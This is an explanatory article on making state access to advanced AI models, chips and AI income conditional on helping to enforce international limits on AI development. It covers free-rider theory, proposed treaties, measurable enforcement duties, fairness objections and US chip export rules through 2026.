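# Making access to advanced AI conditional on helping to enforce limits on it

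## The free-rider problem and the terms needed to follow it

Conditional access to AI is a proposed way of getting states to enforce international limits on artificial intelligence. States that had agreed to limit dangerous AI development would receive benefits such as the use of the most capable models, computing power or a share of AI income, but only while they helped enforce the limits. The proposal responds to the free-rider problem, in which the members of a group may all want something done but each prefer to leave the effort and expense to others.

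### One shipment and ten states

Suppose ten states agree to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. An eleventh state, which has not signed, wants to train a system above the cap and orders the chips from a company in one of the ten. That member can refuse the export licence. Refusing would make all ten states safer, but only that member would bear the cost, because its company would lose a profitable sale.

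Suppose blocking the shipment costs the exporting state 100 in lost sales and is worth 30 to each of the ten states, including the exporter. As a group they gain 300 and lose 100, so they should want the shipment blocked. But the exporter gains only 30 for its loss of 100, which leaves it 70 worse off than if it had allowed the shipment. If it considers only its own gains and losses, it will allow the shipment.

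Suppose many such orders are placed with companies in several of the ten members. A member that sells while the others refuse keeps the income and still benefits from the safety their refusals provide. This is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions under which to expect it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and its choice has little effect on what the others do. The problem is worse if every member sells for these reasons, because then all the chips are sold and no member gets the safety.

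The free-rider problem does not apply to every state. A state with enough at stake may block the shipment for its own sake. If the exporter had valued the block at 120, it would have needed no inducement. This is most likely for the largest AI powers, which is one reason to think that a few of them could carry much of the burden. A state may also believe that the danger is small. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg introduced an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation by observing that governments perceive AI risk very differently, above all between the developed and the developing world. A government that places no value on the block is not free riding when it sells, because it disagrees about the danger, and anyone who wants its help is buying a service from it.

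The exporter in the example may honour the agreement by keeping its own training below the cap, but leave others to enforce it. Game theorists call this second-order free riding. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) describes a cooperator who will not help to sanction defectors. He escapes punishment because he contributes to the common good, and he also avoids the cost of punishing others.

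The other nine could penalise the exporter, say by cutting back trade with it, but each would lose some trade by doing so and would rather leave the cutting to the other eight. The sociologist Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, argued formally that anyone who rewards or punishes others to make them act together provides a public good, and so faces a free-rider problem of her own. One answer is to add a second layer of incentives, aimed at those who do the rewarding or punishing. In Oliver's example, the organisers of workplace charity drives give business leaders luncheons and thank-you notices in the newspaper for pressing their employees to donate.

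The layers need not go on forever, because the costs differ from one to the next. Oliver showed that it can be rational to reward or punish others over a job even when it would not be rational to do the job oneself. In the shipment case, cutting the exporter off from an online service might cost the provider 5, while the lost sale costs the exporter 100. Chen and colleagues modelled another solution, in which cooperators share the duty to punish instead of leaving it permanently to the same ones. In well-mixed populations, this led to two stable outcomes, full cooperation and full defection, so a group that starts out defecting can stay that way.

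Evidence from people points to something similar. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, put hypothetical cases to the Turkana of Kenya, who rely on informal punishment by peers to get men to join dangerous raids and wars. Her subjects wanted to punish those who failed to sanction a shirker, and also those who sanctioned irresponsibly. *Cooperation in social dilemmas* suggests that rewarding those who punish may work better than punishing those who do not. None of this work studied governments, which, unlike Turkana warriors, answer to exporters and voters, but it does suggest that the duty to enforce needs its own rewards or penalties.

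### Restraining oneself and enforcing limits on others

Here, a "restraint regime" means an agreement among states to limit dangerous AI development, with means to check and enforce it. Members would have a duty to keep their own AI development within the limits, which is restraint, and a duty to help make others do so, which is enforcement. Conditional access matters mainly for enforcement duties.

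*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of such an agreement, and it contains both self-restraint and enforcement. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also require any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored building. To enforce the limits, members would use export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, then sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort would disrupt a dangerous project.

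Whether an act counts as enforcement depends on whose AI development it restricts. In the chip shipment example, a government that refuses an export licence is holding back its own company, but the refusal is still enforcement because it limits somebody else's AI project. The line is therefore not the one between holding back and doing something, which is similar to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between constraining oneself (polluting less) and contributing resources (volunteering for military service).

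Inspection can involve either restraining oneself or helping to enforce limits on others. A state that opens its data centres to inspectors is restraining itself, while one that lends its intelligence analysts to the search for hidden chips abroad is helping to enforce. But inspection alone doesn't change anyone's incentives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes verification, which provides information about the other party, from enforcement, which makes defection less attractive.

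Self-restraint would probably work only until other developers caught up. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would last until the next-closest developer caught up, which they thought would probably take a couple of years. These estimates are rough, and the field has changed since then.

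The claim that the problem will get worse is easier to defend than any estimate of when. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a cap on computing power does not stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep improving what developers can do under the cap. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the rate stays close to that, a shipment too small to matter today could matter in two years, and blocking shipments would take more work.

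Most states do not train frontier models, so a cap on training requires them to give up almost nothing. A regime that required only self-restraint would count nearly all of them as members in good standing, while the few states with chip factories, export-control offices and capable intelligence services did the work of enforcing the cap.

### What a regime could grant or withhold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build and control these models under whatever rules their governments impose. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, describes AI development more broadly as concentrated in a few high-income countries and China.

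Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. Developers keep some weights secret and publish others, and once weights are published, nobody controls them. Clare and colleagues report hundreds of millions of downloads of open models across more than 150 countries.

With API access, a customer's software sends requests to a model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), while the provider keeps the weights. The provider decides whom to serve and can end the service, though its home government may overrule it.

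Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Control of it is divided among the firms that design and make the chips, the owners of the data centres and the governments that license exports. Ho and colleagues listed American, Japanese and Dutch controls on sales to China. Washington has since made exceptions, allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

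An AI dividend would be money or services provided to states and funded by income from advanced AI. Today that income goes to the companies, their investors and the governments that tax them. Clare and colleagues collect several proposals for sharing it more widely, including pledges by companies to give away profits above a threshold and a global fund that would hold shares in AI companies and distribute the returns.

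Unlike the safety that a cap provides, all of these can be withheld. The eleventh state shares in that safety even while it orders its chips, but a provider can refuse it an account. Economists call a benefit excludable if its supplier can keep it from those who do not contribute. An excludable benefit that members can share without using it up, such as a theatre performance, is a club good. Organisers have long paired excludable benefits with non-excludable ones. In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson noticed that trade unions win gains from which no worker can be excluded, and recruit members by offering them things like cheap insurance.

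A state receiving access makes the same calculation whether access is treated as a reward or its loss as a penalty, but the distinction matters to the supplier. Oliver pointed out that rewards go to everyone who cooperates, so their total cost rises as more do, while punishments fall only on those who refuse and cost little once nearly everyone complies. The exception is a reward that costs no more to give to many than to few. Model weights come close to this because they can be copied, chips do not, and API access is somewhere in between because each request uses some of the provider's compute.

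### Dues, common budgets and exclusion

States often help one another voluntarily, and a regime could begin that way, with each member announcing what it will do. But the exporter with 70 to lose can easily refuse a request for voluntary help. Three devices make helping an obligation.

- **Dues fixed by formula.** Members owe a sum that a formula sets, as they do to the regular budget of the United Nations; this can compel a payment in law, but it cannot make a government refuse an export licence.
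- **A common budget.** Members pay agreed shares into a joint fund, as NATO's members do for some shared facilities and staff; this can compel them to finance what the group has chosen to buy, and it has no hold over what each does with its own forces, laws and companies.
- **Exclusion.** Members withhold a benefit from any state that does not contribute; this can put pressure behind any duty whose performance the others can observe, but only up to the value that the state places on the benefit.

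In the shipment case, dues could compensate the exporter. If the other nine states paid it about 8 each, they would cover its loss of 70 and still be about 22 ahead. Someone would have to assess the loss, though, and the exporter has an incentive to exaggerate it. A common budget could also pay for customs inspectors, or even for buying the chips before the eleventh state could. Exclusion affects the licence decision directly, because the nine tell the exporter that it will lose access to their models if it sells. The exporter must value that access at more than 70, and at a good deal more if the sale might go unnoticed. The nine must also be willing to carry out the threat, which raises the second-order free-rider problem again. A group can combine these devices, for example by making exclusion the penalty for unpaid dues.

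### The state of the evidence

There is no restraint regime with binding enforcement duties. Scher and colleagues say the political will to adopt their draft does not yet exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that plans for an international AI agency face some of the same obstacles as the plans made after 1945 to put atomic energy under international control.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the American government's new name for AI. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the two governments might agree to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive governance. In November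 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Britain has the most ambitious current plan. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (30 November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact's four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good ends. None of them makes any state responsible for enforcing anything against another state.

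Anyone designing such a bargain has to rely on indirect evidence. Existing proposals describe what states would be asked to do, but they haven't been tested on a finance ministry that is reluctant to pay. Other fields, such as United Nations dues, NATO budgets, the ozone treaty and the rules on nuclear supply, offer decades of evidence about how states actually behave, but the stakes differ from those in AI. National export policy is the closest in subject, because governments already decide who may buy advanced chips and on what terms. But the exporting government sets those terms for its own purposes, and it and the buyer have not agreed on a common limit to enforce.

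## What states would have to do in return for access: the proposals

Several authors have designed bargains in which a state gets access to AI, or to the chips behind it, in return for acting to reduce the danger. Any such bargain needs a duty, a benefit, a test of whether the member has done its duty, and somebody to judge the result. The existing designs cover the regulation of AI at home in detail but include much less on what a member must do to enforce limits on anyone else.

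### Why suppliers would share, and what they could share

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is economic. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise incomes and improve public services where they live, but the market may be slow to bring it to them. The second is self-determination, because without sharing, most countries will depend on foreign systems they had no part in shaping. The third is geopolitical. A state with leading AI companies can use access to win partners, open markets for those companies, and persuade other governments to follow safety rules or help enforce export controls.

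Only the geopolitical motive gives a supplier much reason to demand help with enforcement. A donor that wants to reduce poverty defeats its own purpose if it cuts off a poor country with lax customs controls, and the country knows this. The threat to withhold access is therefore more believable from a supplier that wants something in return.

The benefits come in three forms: the resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and a share of the money. Dennis and colleagues warn that competing interests may prevent any agreement on sharing these, and that rivalry between the leading states may limit what they are willing to share. Sharing could also be redundant if the market spreads the benefits anyway. That would be a serious problem for a conditional bargain, because a government will not do much to earn something its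 citizens can already buy. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries by early 2025.

### Four proposed bargains

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is loosely modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and coordinate to stop non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk models. O'Keefe meant the sharing to compensate states for what they give up under the other two commitments. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

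Belfield (2024) drew on the same nuclear precedent in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* to propose two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and monitor whether states applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state not found compliant. A state that later complied could ask the members to reassess it. Belfield wanted the controls to be narrow, and he estimated that these chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. He also explored a joint American and allied project to build frontier AI, in which partners would gain access by contributing to the work.

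*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an International AI Organization certify whole jurisdictions, rather than companies or projects, for compliance with international oversight standards. States could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. If a parts maker used AI from an uncertified country, for example, the ban could apply to cars that contained its parts. A country with no interest in frontier models might therefore still want certification to protect its exports.

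The draft by Scher and colleagues has the strictest limits, and the main benefit it offers members is permission to own and make AI chips under monitoring. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. Because a state could join, build up its chip industry and then leave, even a sale of chipmaking equipment between members would need the consensus of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China.

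Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet and use AI models through an API. Scher and colleagues mention banning both as a further step if necessary. Most governments probably only want to use AI and have no plans to own large clusters of chips, so without such a ban they would lose little by staying out.

| Proposal | Duty at home | Duty concerning others | Benefit | Test and judge |
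|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI to common safety standards | Coordinate controls on chips, cloud computing and model weights to keep high-risk models from non-members | Frontier hardware and software; for poorer members, also training or cash | Inspections by an international body, reviews by other members, and powerful members' own intelligence |
| Trager and colleagues | Meet international oversight standards | Restrict trade with uncertified jurisdictions, if states adopt this rule | Trade with certified states | An International AI Organization certifies each jurisdiction |
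| Belfield | Apply the agency's safeguards and track advanced chips | Refuse large chip exports to states not found compliant | Permission to import advanced chips in quantity | An International AI Agency monitors; members can reassess a state that improves |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban large training runs, restrict research and place chip clusters under monitoring | Refuse unauthorised chip sales, protect whistleblowers, and assist or not impede action against non-members | Permission to own and make AI chips | A technical body collects evidence; the Executive Council rules on violations |

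### How much enforcement the proposals require

All four proposals require members to comply at home. Those by O'Keefe, Belfield, and Scher and colleagues also require members to enforce limits on others. Trager and colleagues leave this open, since a jurisdiction's certification could depend on whether it restricts trade with uncertified jurisdictions.

The count looks less impressive when one considers which members would have to act. In the example of the ten states and the chip shipment, the draft by Scher and colleagues would give the exporting state a real enforcement duty, because that state could not sell the chips without authorisation. If it sold them anyway, the Executive Council could order it to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions against it.

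The other nine members have no chips to withhold. Each must assist, or "not impede", reasonable measures against dangerous AI development in non-member states, so a member can comply by not obstructing them. The draft encourages members to help detect such development but does not oblige them to. They may take action against a dangerous project as a last resort, and they must not retaliate against another member that does so properly. They must offer asylum or similar protection to whistleblowers, which could be valuable but will rarely be a burden. The nine would not pay for the central organisation, because the members of the Executive Council fund its regular budget. The exporter would still lose its 100, and nothing in the draft requires the states that gain from its refusal to export to share the loss.

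Scher and colleagues think surveillance need not be compulsory, because superintelligence would threaten every state and so each already has a strong incentive to watch for it. This is plausible for the United States and China, whose own intelligence services might be the ones to find a hidden project. It is much less plausible for a medium-sized country, which can free ride if it expects the United States and China to search anyway.

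A better defence of asking so little is that Belfield's agreement needs the active participation of only a small group of countries. He points out that the companies at the critical steps of making advanced chips are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those governments refuse to export, it may not matter much that a hundred others do nothing, and a treaty with light duties will attract more members. I find this somewhat convincing for new chips, but less so for chips that have already left the factory. Smugglers can move those through third countries, and a developer can rent them from a data centre that doesn't check how its customers use them. Stopping this takes work by customs officers, police and cloud regulators in countries that make no chips.

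The tests of compliance also mostly concern domestic regulation. O'Keefe would use inspections and peer review to check whether members had implemented the common safety standards. He proposes no comparable test of whether a member had done its share to keep dangerous models from non-members. A government could pass every inspection of its own laboratories while contributing nothing to the third commitment. Before expelling it for that, the other members would have to agree on what it should have done.

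### Turning a vague duty into one that others can check

A duty to "cooperate in non-proliferation" is hard to check, because a government can claim to meet it by sending somebody to meetings. The agreement has to name an act, set a deadline where one makes sense, and require a record that other members can examine. Scher and colleagues already do this for domestic duties. Under their proposal, members would update a register of their chip clusters at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call.

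Drafters could treat enforcement the same way. Some of the duties below build on the proposals, but the measures, and the deadline in the second duty, are illustrations.

1. Refuse to export covered chips to non-members. Auditors would measure the share of exported chips that they find where the export papers place them. Counting refused licences would be a worse measure, because a country might refuse none simply because nobody applied.
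2. Investigate smuggling. The measure is the share of other members' reports about diverted chips that the government answers with written findings within 60 days.
3. Make cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Inspectors could pose as customers, place test orders and record how many the companies catch.
4. Search for undeclared data centres abroad. The regime could count the months of work that a member's analysts supply, and test the analysts on cases where the organisers already know the answer.
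5. Protect people who report violations. The measure is the number of days a government takes to decide an asylum request and issue safe travel documents.
6. Apply penalties that the regime has agreed. The measure is the number of days between the regime's decision and the start of enforcement by the member.

The first duty is probably the easiest to check. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Each holder would be responsible for a chip until they transferred it. Auditors could inspect a random sample, because a data centre capable of frontier training needs so many chips that diverting enough for one should leave evidence.

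Suppose a country has imported 10,000 chips and 200 of them are missing. If auditors check 150 at random, the chance that all 150 are in place is about 0.985²⁰⁰, or 5%, so they have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 17 chips are missing, the same audit would find a gap less than a quarter of the time, and the auditors would need to check roughly 1,600 chips to get back to 95%.

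Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, so diverting even 17 chips could matter. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the amount of training that their draft prohibits. A small diversion is hard to catch, but at least with the training methods of 2025, it would take long enough to become dangerous that repeated audits would have several chances to find it. The calculation also assumes that the registry is complete and that nobody shows the inspectors the same chip twice.

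Detection is much harder to measure. If a country's analysts find no hidden data centres, there may be none, or the analysts may not have looked very hard. Counting their hours gives credit for effort, and the test cases give some idea of skill, but an intelligence service may refuse both. A regime that relied only on what it could measure would probably receive many customs records but too little intelligence.

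Scores can mislead in other ways. A government can put a penalty into force quickly and then ignore evasion. A country with no cloud industry cannot fail the third duty, so the other members would learn very little from its perfect record on it. Before comparing records, the regime would have to check which duties each member can perform. Even so, a member that takes nine months to answer a report about smuggled chips would have something specific to explain, which it would not under a general promise to cooperate.

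### The objection that access should not be a payment for obedience

If poorer countries have a just claim to some of the benefits of AI, a supplier that makes them earn those benefits is demanding something in return for what it already owes them. One basis for the claim is that everyone bears the risks of frontier AI, including people in countries that had no say in building it. On this view, access or income is partly compensation for those risks, and making it depend on enforcement means that the people who are owed compensation have to work for the states that owe it.

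Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. That would be a failure for anyone who wants sharing to promote self-determination, though a government with geopolitical motives might consider it a success. Belfield expects critics to say of conditional access what they have long said of the nuclear treaty, that it unfairly divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent the conditions.

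The complaint is stronger when the states that must obey the conditions cannot change them. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, amendments take effect when the Executive Council reaches consensus. Other members may recommend changes, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. If the Council never expanded beyond the United States and China, those two countries could rewrite every other member's duties.

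O'Keefe partly addresses this concern. He proposes putting likely recipients in charge of working out which benefits they would find attractive, and having them well represented from the start in shaping the whole agreement. He also acknowledges that some in the Global South feel that earlier programmes, such as those for sharing the benefits of nuclear technology, fell short of their aims. Governments with that experience may reasonably want to see the benefits before taking on the duties.

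The main reply to the objection is that unconditional sharing can spread dangerous capabilities. O'Keefe worries that a recipient could break the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it has received. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing could make competition between developers more dangerous. The recipient's neighbours also have a just claim not to be endangered by what a supplier hands over. In the case of nuclear power, people generally accept that a just claim to its benefits does not include a claim to unguarded enriched uranium.

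I think this reply is right, but it justifies only some of the conditions. It supports requiring a recipient to guard its chips, refuse to resell them and admit inspectors, because those conditions address the danger that sharing creates. It does not justify cutting off a country's medical AI service because the country failed to impose sanctions on a third state. That condition needs a different argument, such as that a country protected by the regime should share the burden of running it. This is persuasive for a rich country, but a poor country that has never trained a frontier model can answer that the companies and governments profiting from the danger should pay to contain it.

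Belfield also replies by comparing his conditions with existing export controls. When he wrote in 2024, American controls denied China advanced chips outright, and his agreement would at least have given it a way to earn access. Washington later decided to license some sales, which weakens the comparison for China. But a state that cannot buy chips on any terms may still be better off with conditions, even ones it considers unfair.

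A regime could also make only some benefits conditional. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with low-risk kinds of sharing, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. Suppliers could provide these to every country unconditionally and reserve advanced chips and the most capable models for states that perform their enforcement duties. This would satisfy much of the demand for justice without spreading dangerous capabilities. It would also reduce the regime's leverage, especially over governments that mainly want software for clinics and schools. Governments that want chips for large data centres would still have a strong reason to help with enforcement.

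## Conditions governments already attach to chips and AI partnerships

The United States already makes some countries' access to advanced AI chips depend partly on how well their governments enforce American export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses these exports, set the conditions in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule offers access in return for enforcement, but the US government's aim was to keep computing power from China and a few other countries, and it has accepted no limit on its own AI development.

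### What the November 2026 chip rule asks of other governments

BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies since October 2022, but those companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China. BIS had once advised that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

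The new rule covers rented chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Scher and colleagues, by comparison, would start monitoring clusters at about 16 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked sites, and if a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use.

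Those duties fall on companies, while the part that concerns governments is a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, gives the reason that these five countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sent there may end up with forbidden users. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed such licences.

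BIS will decide applications for the five countries case by case. It will consider American national security and foreign policy, the effectiveness of the country's export controls, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The last two are enforcement duties in the sense used here because they involve limiting somebody else's AI project, as a Malaysian customs officer would by stopping a crate of chips on its way to China.

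Under the rule, BIS will also watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. It may also blacklist the foreign companies and people involved, or temporarily bar exports to them. Import restrictions could hurt a country that has little interest in AI chips but sells a lot to American customers. Trager and colleagues proposed the same kind of trade pressure. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

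These conditions are much vaguer than a duty to answer every report of smuggled chips within 60 days. BIS's summary of the rule does not define "tolerate", and neither the summary nor the licensing criteria specifies how many investigations or seizures would be enough. The vagueness helps Washington somewhat, because a government cannot satisfy BIS by meeting a numerical target while ignoring the smuggling that the target misses. But it also weakens the incentive to enforce, because Washington could refuse licences on foreign-policy grounds even after a country improved its customs service, or allow chips to go to a country with poor controls because it needed that country's help with something else.

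BIS may refuse an exporter's licence application partly because officials in the buyer's country have done a poor job. The buyer could then press its government to do better, which may be what BIS wants. But a small data-centre company may have no influence over its customs service, and its government may not care much if the company loses an order.

American companies are largely exempt from the five-country requirement. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the chips. An American cloud company could therefore keep expanding in Malaysia even if BIS thought poorly of Malaysia's export controls. The Malaysian government would still get the investment and the construction work, while Malaysian-owned data centres lost business. That leaves BIS with less leverage over the government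 than the licence requirement suggests. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the limit on renting chips to Chinese companies has no such exemption. Import restrictions could also affect a country's exporters, whoever owns its data centres.

It is too early to know whether the conditions will change what governments do. The Vanguard USA reports that, shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS wants steps like this, but it is unclear whether Malaysia was anticipating the rule or had its own reasons.

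A government might also wait to see whether the rule survives. WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate everything the rule covers. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's doubt is mainly about rented computing power, since licensing chip shipments to Malaysia or Brazil is ordinary export control. The administration also seems to have been divided. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that departments disagreed over whether to issue it.

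### Whether the rule covers the United Arab Emirates

Law firms have described the United Arab Emirates' position differently. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists it alongside the five countries as a destination that needs a licence, while WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) name only the five, as does the official summary.

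Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule BIS issued in July, moved the Emirates into a favoured group of countries called A:5. BIS was not enforcing the licence requirement for advanced chips for other members of that group, but it kept the requirement for the Emirates, with an exemption for approved buyers.

Exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates need a US licence unless the buyer is approved. The Emirates is not one of the five countries that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named in November as diversion risks. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the licence requirement new, but BIS was already enforcing it in July. The firm probably lists it among the November changes because BIS was then replacing its worldwide licence requirement with a list of particular destinations. The limit on renting chips to Chinese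 companies applies in the Emirates, as it does everywhere.

The July rule is also the clearest case of Washington rewarding a government for enforcement. BIS raised the country's status partly "in recognition of the UAE's commitment to implementing effective export controls". BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with Emirati authorities to stop smuggling networks from using the country's ports and airports. In return, advanced chips can go without a licence to Emirati government agencies, the Emirati AI companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. The government and some approved companies also gained easier access to military equipment and to technology for oil production, desalination and nuclear power.

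It is hard to know how much of this the Emirates earned by enforcing export controls. BIS also cited the country's help against Iran, its position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. Another country could adopt the same customs procedures and still be unable to offer any of these. Some of the terms are also unrelated to enforcement. For example, the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and the companies will have to apply again if they have not become American by then.

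### The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced

The Biden administration had planned a more systematic version of this bargain. In 2024, BIS created a way for approved data centres abroad to get advanced chips faster. An operator had to pass a review of its security and customers, and the host government had to give Washington assurances about the technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024).

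In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended export licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to companies and destinations that accepted safety and security terms.

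The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the top tier could import chips without individual licences. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 close partners in this tier, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached its cap. BIS would normally refuse applications for the most sensitive destinations, including China. Small orders were exempt, up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s on the conversion used above.

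Data-centre operators could avoid the country caps by accepting further conditions. A company from the United States or a close partner could obtain one authorisation to build in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. Companies from elsewhere could obtain authorisations to build in particular places, up to a set size. Both kinds of operator had to meet security requirements and report to BIS.

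Most of these terms applied to companies, but one offer was for governments. When it announced the rule, the White House said a middle-tier government could double its country's cap by signing an arrangement to align its export controls and technology security with Washington's. This was closer to trading access for enforcement than anything in the November 2026 rule, because a government would know in advance how much more it would receive.

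In May 2025, a few days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, so no government had time to show whether the offer would have worked. Morrison Foerster says that industry and America's partners and allies had protested against the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, removing the tiers, the control on model weights and the special authorisation for data centres.

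The episode does show how quickly a supplier can withdraw an offer. A middle-tier government that began reforming its export controls in January 2025 to earn a larger allocation would have lost that opportunity four months later, and a customs agency takes much longer than that to build. Governments have reason to be cautious about a new American offer, and about online services too, given the June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models.

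### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Washington also seeks cooperation through joint declarations. Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with a declaration whose first signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

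The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November 2026, the day BIS announced its chip rule. Its language on shared protection and cooperation in enforcement sounds more like a joint duty than anything in the chip rule. But declarations are normally political commitments, and a signatory that neglects one does not face the legal consequences of breaking a treaty. The chip rule legally binds exporters. A foreign government has no legal duty to BIS under it, though its companies may lose licences if the government does too little.

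Signing the Pax Silica declaration has not guaranteed favourable treatment either. BIS put Singapore on the list of five even though it was among the first signatories. Israel was also an early signatory, but Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, so those without separate approval face immediate disruption. The Emirates got its better access through a rule written only for it. A government deciding how much to spend on enforcement would learn more from these decisions than from the declarations.

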